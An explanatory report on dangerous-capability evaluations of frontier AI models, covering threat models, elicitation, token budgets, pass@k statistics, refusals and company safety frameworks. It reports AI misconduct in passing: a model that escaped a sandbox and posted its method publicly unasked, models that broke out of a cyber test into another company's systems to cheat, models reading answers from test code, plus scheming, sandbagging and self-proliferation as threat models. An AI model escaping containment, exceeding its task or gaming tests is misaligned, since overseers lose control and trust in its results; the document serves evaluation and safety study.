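# Dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models: what they track and why they lag behind releases

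## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could cause a specified serious harm, or help a person cause it. These harms include break-ins to computer networks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and the escape of a model from its owners' control. AI companies, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests on the companies' most advanced models. The companies use the results to decide who gets access to a model and with what restrictions.

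In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided against general release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff had found that the model could discover unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives these abilities as the main reason for keeping it from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws. In a later account from the company, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by the model's ability to assemble separate steps into a complete attack.

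Anthropic decided to hold the model back although, by its own account, its safety framework did not require it to. The framework is a published policy that links test results to required precautions. A company's claims about how dangerous its product is are not conclusive, since a reputation for power can also help to sell it, but outside evaluators found much the same. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploiting known flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show how the model would fare against a well-guarded one.

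### The basic terms

Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early and influential case for this kind of testing and gave two reasons to focus it on frontier models. More capable models can do more things, including harmful ones, and researchers understand new models less well than old ones.

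*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's guide for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a skill as a dangerous capability only if it weakens a real obstacle on a believable route to harm, however impressive the skill is. Musheno compares the route to a ladder, with rungs such as staff, materials and money. A state weapons programme starts with most of the rungs in place, while a lone beginner has few. A model that explains uranium enrichment may add a rung for either of them, but the beginner still has no centrifuges. The relevant measure is therefore uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the model than with other available help.

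An evaluation needs a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. Anthropic, for example, considers separately whether a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and whether it could help expert-backed teams make new and far deadlier ones. For Mythos Preview, the company found it hard to be confident either way about whether the model could help with known weapons, and applied strong filters. It concluded that the model fell short of being able to help with new ones.

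Those filters are an example of safeguards, the measures that limit misuse of a model. Others include training the model to refuse certain requests and checking who holds an account. Safeguards complicate testing because they can hide an ability without removing it. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safeguards. In June 2026, the company released two forms of a new model, Claude Mythos 5 and the more heavily guarded Claude Fable 5, whose results showed how much safeguards can affect scores. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 except where its filters were triggered, and that in those areas it scored like an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testing only Fable 5 in those areas would have revealed very little about the underlying model's abilities.

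Developers usually publish their findings in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that some of them call a model card. In the card for Mythos Preview, which runs to more than 240 pages, Anthropic admits that staff discovered oversights late in the process that had put them at risk of underestimating the model. Even so, the developer writes the card and chooses what to include. Third-party evaluators, who work outside the company that made the model, provide some check on that choice.

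### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model that helps a criminal plan an attack is dangerous, even though it did what its user wanted. A model that breaks a rule because it is over-eager to finish a harmless chore has misbehaved, but it may not have endangered anyone.

One episode in the testing of Mythos Preview provided evidence of both capability and propensity. Researchers gave an early version of the model a secured computer, and a simulated user told it to break out and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, which was evidence of capability because the instructions had asked for an escape. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. This was evidence of propensity because nobody had asked it to do so. Anthropic says all the severe incidents it saw involved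 earlier versions of the model, before some of its most effective corrective training.

A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-behaved model up to that time on nearly every measure, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder and more remote climbs, where the added danger can outweigh the added care. Similarly, people give a more capable model harder work, wider access and less supervision, so a rare lapse can do more damage.

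Both risks appeared together in a real incident in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, as Musheno relates it, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. They had both the skill to carry out an intrusion and the tendency to carry out one that their operators did not intend.

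Tests of capability (what a model can do) and tests of propensity (what it tends to do) support different conclusions. If a model completes a dangerous task, the tester knows that it can. A failure is less conclusive, because the result depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Good behaviour is even harder to interpret, because testers can stage only a small share of the situations a model will meet, and the model may act differently when it recognises a test. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive propensity tests to be the hardest to build. In the meantime, they proposed the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that it was misused or misbehaved. Under that rule, a developer needs to know a model's capabilities before relying on any assurance about its behaviour.

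### Why developers have to test

A developer cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but the model acquires its skills during training, including some that nobody sought. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks. Anthropic attributes the model's ability to carry out attacks to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, a developer could not have avoided the dangerous skill simply by leaving hacking out of the training, because the same training produced the skills that customers pay for.

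A finished model can have abilities its developers have missed. Shevlane and colleagues cite GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to work through a problem step by step could greatly improve its performance. Other abilities appear only in larger models, which limits what developers can predict from small ones.

The paper, by 21 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and other research organisations, argues for a new class of test. General-purpose training tends to produce harmful abilities along with useful ones. People could misuse these abilities, or a model could use them to cause harm without being asked to. Rules for particular uses, such as the "high-risk" applications in the European Union's draft AI Act, do not fully cover the problem, because a sufficiently capable model could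 be dangerous in a setting that looks harmless, so somebody has to examine the model itself. The researchers focused on extreme harms, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and noted that very few existing tests addressed harms that large.

They listed nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
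- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is in a test
- self-proliferation, the ability to break out of its environment, obtain money and computing power, and run further AI systems

They propose that the results should inform whether to train a model, whether and how to release it, what to tell outsiders, and how tightly to guard it against theft.

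This argument is weakest where it moves from "somebody must examine the model" to "tests will find the danger", and Shevlane and colleagues concede much of this. Testers cannot foresee every route to harm. A model might use tools that do not yet exist, or deliberately behave well during testing. A clean result might also create false confidence and speed the release of a risky model. For these reasons, they call evaluation necessary but not sufficient. They also warned that the tests could themselves do harm, for example if a badly run test of self-proliferation let a model actually proliferate. The Hugging Face break-in was a different kind of accident, but it confirmed that tests can do harm.

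In 2024 Mary Phuong, one of the 21, and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the proposal into the first broad programme of tests, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas. To test persuasion and deception, they had people talk with a model instructed to win their trust or talk them into something. The cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To test self-proliferation, the researchers set practical tasks of the kind a model would need to survive on its own, such as installing a language model on a server, and divided them into smaller steps so that they could measure partial progress. The self-reasoning tests required a model to work out facts about its own set-up and change it. The researchers found no strong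 dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. Later models have shown much stronger capabilities. On the UK institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

### A model's path to release

A frontier model usually passes through training, internal use, testing, limited release, general release and later updates. These stages overlap, and testing happens during all of them.

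Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation to begin before training, by studying weaker models for early signs of trouble, and to continue at regular intervals during training. Anthropic does something similar with "snapshots", copies of the model saved at different points. Trials with human participants take a long time, so for Mythos Preview the company ran its biological trials on an earlier snapshot and relied on automated tests to show that the released model had comparable abilities.

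Internal use begins when a company's own staff start working with the model. It can carry its own risks. For example, a model that writes code for AI engineers could insert flaws into it. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first time it had held such a review. Limited release followed on 7 April, when staff had been using some version of the model for six weeks.

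The main round of testing takes place before any release, when in-house teams and invited outsiders examine near-final versions of the model and the developer decides the terms of release. A limited release then adds evidence from real use while relatively few people have access. In April, Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could widely offer models in the same class as Fable 5. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that it released Fable 5 widely in June. Because wide release depended on the safeguards, they needed testing as much as the model did.

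Models need further evaluation after general release because users discover new ways to prompt them, and developers retrain them or connect them to new tools. Shevlane and colleagues recommend fresh tests before any update that could raise the risk. Anthropic released the September 2026 successor, again in two forms, with its own system card. Risk can also change without a change to the model. In October, for example, the company widened a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access with fewer filters.

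Evaluation lag is the delay between a model coming into use and sound evidence about its dangerous capabilities becoming available. There is more than one way to measure it because different groups first gain access to a model on different dates.

### Who does the testing

The companies' own teams do most of the evaluation. They know how a model was made and have fuller access to it than any outsider. METR, an American nonprofit, concentrates on how much a model can do without human help. It began as ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model before their wider release, and it also tested Mythos Preview. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks mainly for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge.

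The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, but it depends on developers for early access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It still works on methods, and in late November 2026 it asked for public comment on a draft guide to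 measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

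## How an evaluation is designed, run and scored

A system card usually reports an evaluation result as a percentage beside a threshold. Testers make a series of decisions to arrive at those two numbers, and a mistake in any of them can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents most of these decisions for the model's biological tests.

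### From threat to test

OpenAI began with a threat model in which a novice tries to make a known biological weapon. It then looked for the obstacles most likely to stop the novice and settled on laboratory skill. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. Another part is working out why an experiment has failed. A model that could supply both would remove an obstacle that reading alone does not.

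Testers can misjudge which step most limits an attacker. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives an example. Experts might agree that inventing a new biological threat is the hard part, but a model that is bad at this could still help in ways that nobody tested. Testers also tend to examine one model at a time, while an attacker could take ideas from one and practical details from another.

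Testers can't safely have a model help build a real weapon, so they need proxies, or stand-in tasks. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions on the stages of making a biological threat, choosing points that only people with hands-on experience would be likely to know. OpenAI has never published the questions, which keeps the answers out of training data. Tasks can still reveal their answers in other ways. In an older test, the model had to pick which proteins in each set of five would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model inferred that there was only one, because a variable name in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

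A score means little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. On a set of 322 virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For 60 questions on tacit knowledge, it set the threshold at 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's most common answer tends to be right more often than its typical member, so a model could match many individual experts on this test without reaching the threshold. The samples of experts are also small. OpenAI based another threshold on the 80th percentile of 12 experts, a figure that depends on the scores of two or three people.

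### Five kinds of instrument

Testers choose among several instruments, which differ in cost and in the conclusions they support.

| Instrument | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | What a model knows, cheaply and in the same way for every model | Whether anyone could turn the answers into action |
| Agent tasks | Whether a model can carry out a series of actions with software tools | How it would fare against obstacles missing from the test |
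| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities | Whether a dangerous result is possible at all | How often it would occur, or what another team would have found |
| Controlled uplift studies | How much access to a model changes people's performance | Small effects, unless there are many participants |
| Comparison with an already assessed model | Whether a weaker or similar model needs full testing | New kinds of ability, or mistakes in the earlier assessment |

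The quickest method is to compare the new model with an older one, which developers can do within days. Anthropic used this method in June 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5, which it judged less capable than models it had already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with such a comparison. If the new model is not clearly weaker, testers check specific bottlenecks, and if no bottleneck remains, they simulate large parts of the threat. In practice, testers often run these stages in parallel.

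In controlled uplift studies, some participants use a model while others have only ordinary resources such as the internet. These studies come closest to measuring how much a model would help an attacker, but the organisers have to provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. They are also too expensive to repeat for every release.

Experts can catch mistakes that an automatic grader might miss. When OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser, its experts supervised the work but could not contribute ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. This was strong evidence of ability, but a test on one browser is not enough to estimate a success rate.

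### Elicitation

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers measure and what someone could get from the model with more effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a score published without its set-up describes only a testing configuration.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and repeated turns, can greatly change the model's score. In one early test of exploiting a common type of memory flaw, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of the problems. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that a new scaffold raised the same model's score to 71% with a single attempt and to 100% with several.

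More recent evidence is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and the simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two, so the tools may explain part of the difference.

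METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found much less to gain from a better scaffold. It compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the specialised coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built around their models. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it found no statistically significant difference in time horizon, the length of task a model can be expected to complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The two findings are compatible because a competent scaffold may already capture most of what a model can do, while a poor one can hide a great deal. Testers cannot be sure in advance whether their scaffold is good enough.

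The amount of computing a model may use during a test matters at least as much. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raised these caps for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room and could submit more than one answer. Raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but almost nothing on medical conversations. On cybersecurity exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

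Token caps distort estimates most for long tasks, because models run out of tokens on them. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

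An attacker could afford budgets of this size. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of a 50-million-token run at about $10. Testers pay more because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. In this study, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the one before. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that a tenfold increase in tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

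These results may not carry over to biology. In the cyber tests, the model got automatic feedback when it succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback on a set of difficult academic questions. Repeated submissions added 25 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. A hacker can often find out at once whether an attack works, but someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days for a result and then be unable to interpret it.

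Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It is most relevant when attackers could also fine-tune the model, because a company has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or thieves have stolen them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that fine-tuning is limited because nobody can assemble training examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

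There is no agreed point at which testers have done enough. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically manage, leaving a margin for better techniques, and treating the result as valid for a limited time. To meet this standard, testers must be at least as good at using the model as the people they are worried about. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can match amateurs but doubt they can match states. They add that the standard does not suit the risk of a model acting on its own, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out.

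### With and without safeguards

On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge, whether Astra falls above or below the 80% threshold depends solely on how refusals are scored. OpenAI reports that Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%, and fully or partly refused 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct to be cautious, which raises the score to 90%. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio leaves refusals out of the total in its own tests, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%.

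Developers can avoid refusals during testing by using a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained not to refuse, but this training produces a somewhat different model. On a test of predicting how protein changes affect function, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two other biological design tests. OpenAI ran both versions, which is safer than assuming that the helpful-only version is always stronger.

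Outside evaluators often have access only to the version of a model with safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test of long tasks in which Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and a weaker model took over partway through. The evaluators had to separate the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those the two models shared.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results from testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them, and tests with safeguards show how hard bypassing them would be. If a model lacks dangerous abilities and also refuses dangerous requests, even publishing its weights may be safe. If it lacks the abilities but complies, the company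 has learned that it needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model. A capable model that refuses may be suitable for restricted access, provided that the company protects the weights. A capable model that complies should not be released until its safeguards improve.

The researchers illustrated the argument with four models then in use. They estimated underlying ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. They measured compliance by rewriting some of the questions as open-ended requests and keeping the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored similarly on the multiple-choice questions, at 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and had lower accuracy, at 55% and 45%. A test of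 knowledge alone would not have shown the large difference in compliance between o1 and GPT-4o.

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is an illustration, not a safety assessment. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used questions that looked harmless enough for the safeguarded models to answer. GPT-4o's compliance rate is based on only 39 requests, which gives it a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The verdicts also depend on what level of accuracy is considered too dangerous. If 60% is too dangerous, GPT-4o should not have been on the market, but if anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models pass.

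Bowen and colleagues argue that companies and governments need to plan for the failure of safeguards and for more capable models. This is their reply to the objection that a developer needs to show only that a model cannot do harm or that it reliably refuses to, not both. Some developers now report both capability and refusal results for at least some tests. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version fell well short of running one by itself, and the fully trained version refused.

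### Repeated runs

A model may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next, so testers run each task several times. A few failures are still weak evidence that the model can't do the task, because a model that succeeds only occasionally will often fail several times in a row.

Suppose that a model has a true success rate of *p* on a task and that its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with *n* failures, set this chance to 5%:

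(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all 100 runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. Five runs is a common number, but it is too few for the approximation. If all five fail, the exact equation gives an upper bound of 45%.

Even a low success rate can be enough for a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A tester who saw 100 failures in 100 attempts could not rule out a 2% success rate.

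*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) shows the same effect with harmless problems. Researchers collected problems that a model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. When the model tried each problem another 128 times, it solved about 19% of them. For many of the problems it had seemed unable to solve, the model had a small chance of success and had been unlucky in the first 128 attempts.

The usual measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the definition for a single problem:

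pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Testers do not know *p*, and substituting the observed success rate gives a biased answer. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the standard correction. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose that a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs and the tester wants pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs from the ten, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Substituting the observed rate of 20% into the simpler formula would give 49%.

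These formulas assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts may fail for the same reason, in which case extra tries add less. An attacker must also be able to recognise a success and keep trying after failures. A high *k* therefore suits a search for a software flaw on a private computer, where a thousand failures can go unnoticed, much better than an intrusion into a guarded network, where the attacker may get only one chance.

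For the same reason, a report should give the average success rate as well as the share of tasks the model solved at least once. OpenAI reports that when Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios, the model solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. With few runs, a range of plausible success rates is more informative than either figure. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) discusses Bayesian methods that produce such a range.

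### Scoring and judgement

Software can grade a task with a clear end point, such as retrieving a hidden file. Open-ended answers need a human expert or another AI model as judge. Both kinds of grading can go wrong. When METR compared scaffolds, it found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. One of OpenAI's retired biological tests graded DNA designs against another AI model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to reproduce that model's mistakes.

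Scores can also be too high. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws in browser software, but it had probably read about some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra still did far better than its predecessor. Developers often describe a score as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is true only if the model earned the score by using the ability the test is meant to measure.

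The last step is to compare the results with a capability threshold, which usually requires judgement. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative marks on three of four tests of laboratory skill, though OpenAI suspected two of the three had become too easy. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as able to give novices meaningful help. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest threshold refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A benchmark score alone cannot establish that a model can do this. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached it, after further tests that included expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system.

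Outside evaluators need judgement too, and some of their evidence comes from the company they are assessing. When METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk, it relied on both its own tests and OpenAI's statements about how the model was trained.

### Can a failed test rule out a danger?

A common objection to these evaluations is that they measure proxies rather than harm. Answering virology questions is different from growing a virus, and breaking into a practice network is different from breaking into a bank. Barnett and Thiergart add that a test can understate the danger as well as overstate it, because a model may have opportunities in the real world that it lacked in the test.

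Defenders of testing can argue that a proxy need not resemble the real task if it is easier. A model that cannot break into an undefended practice network should not be able to break into a defended one. On this view, failing the test can rule out the danger, though passing it proves little about harm. OpenAI reasons this way about its protein test, which is more constrained than open-ended biological design, so a low score may indicate that the more dangerous ability is also limited.

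The logic is sound under two conditions. The model must fail the easier task because it lacks the ability, and not because of a small token budget, a refusal, too few runs or deliberate underperformance. The easier task must also be one that an attacker cannot avoid. For example, a model that predicts protein function badly could still help a team that tests its designs in a laboratory, because trial and error can replace prediction.

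Tasks are also hard to rank by difficulty, because an order that holds for people may not hold for models and can change from one model to the next. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, even as average scores rose.

A model's failure on AISI's practice networks can be misleading, even though these networks are easier targets than real ones and failure on them should therefore help rule out dangers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate network but not a second one, which simulated an industrial control system. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. McFadyen and colleagues record that a later version of Mythos Preview completed both networks.

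A score well below the threshold is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, provided that the threshold marks where the danger begins. On a test of predicting which animal cells a coronavirus can enter, the better version of Astra scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set that threshold through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes the choice as preliminary.

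## Which capabilities companies and laws track, and when they require tests

The score of 0.75 that OpenAI set for predicting coronavirus infection applies to a single benchmark. A capability threshold is a broader description, usually a sentence or two in a company's safety framework, of something a model could do in the real world. The company commits to applying stronger precautions to any model that can do it, and its staff use benchmark scores to help judge whether a model can.

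### How a capability threshold works

Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold is typical. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". To write such thresholds, the company traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and looks for the smallest set of abilities the model would need.

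No single test can show that a model has crossed this threshold, because the threshold contains no number and the expected harm depends on attackers and defenders as well as on the model. The company therefore sets a lower "alert threshold", which should give warning before a model reaches the real one. If test results exceed the alert threshold, staff examine the model more closely, with outside experts where needed, and draw up a response. If they decide that the model is still far from the real threshold and that its risks remain acceptable, they may move the alert threshold.

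If Google DeepMind concludes that a model has reached the real threshold, it must protect the model's weights from theft and add safeguards against misuse. For models with dangerous cybersecurity capabilities, it recommends a security level that starts from a scale devised by the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it before outside release.

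If a rival's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind's reviewers can count this in favour of release, because a further release adds less danger. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others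 continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research.

The argument has some force, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic partly answers this with conditional promises. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions hold.

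### What each framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI used this version to classify GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although it had announced in August that it would revise the framework. Anthropic's current framework dates from July 2026 and Google DeepMind's from April 2026.

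| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, at High and Critical | Separate thresholds for known and new weapons | One critical level and one lower level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research, with no threshold | No threshold | Covered by the same levels as biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyber-offence | Tracked, at High and Critical | No threshold | One critical level |
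| Automation of AI research | Tracked, at High and Critical | One threshold | Two critical levels |
| Deception and evasion of control | Under research, with no threshold | A threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | One lower level, for stealth and situational awareness |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Outside the framework since 2025 | No threshold | One critical level, marked exploratory |

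The frameworks can differ considerably even where they track the same capability. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which it revised in May 2026, covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. Google DeepMind's critical level concerns people with low to medium resources and does not distinguish between known and new weapons.

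The automation of AI research is the hardest area to define. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as at least a doubling of the rate of progress. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down.

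Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research applies to a model that people have already used to substantially accelerate AI development. A test before release cannot show this. The company may therefore draw on its own experience with its models, but some of that evidence will come only after the model has been in use for a while.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. A model reached its thresholds only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, so a model that merely made an attack easier might not qualify. The framework's 2026 successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, adds loss of control.

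In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, set numerical limits on how its models behave. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons and similar subjects, and lie less than half the time on a particular honesty benchmark. These limits are easy to check, but they measure refusals and honesty rather than what a model is able to do, so a model with great destructive ability could meet both.

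In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a joint framework in July 2025 that covers cyber-offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for outcomes that developers should never allow. Its list of risks is close to Google DeepMind's, so national differences don't fully explain the disagreements between companies.

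### Which models have crossed a threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) first warned publicly that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model at that level 27 days later. The company also treats Astra as High in biology, the level for models that can meaningfully help novices.

A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has placed at this level. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

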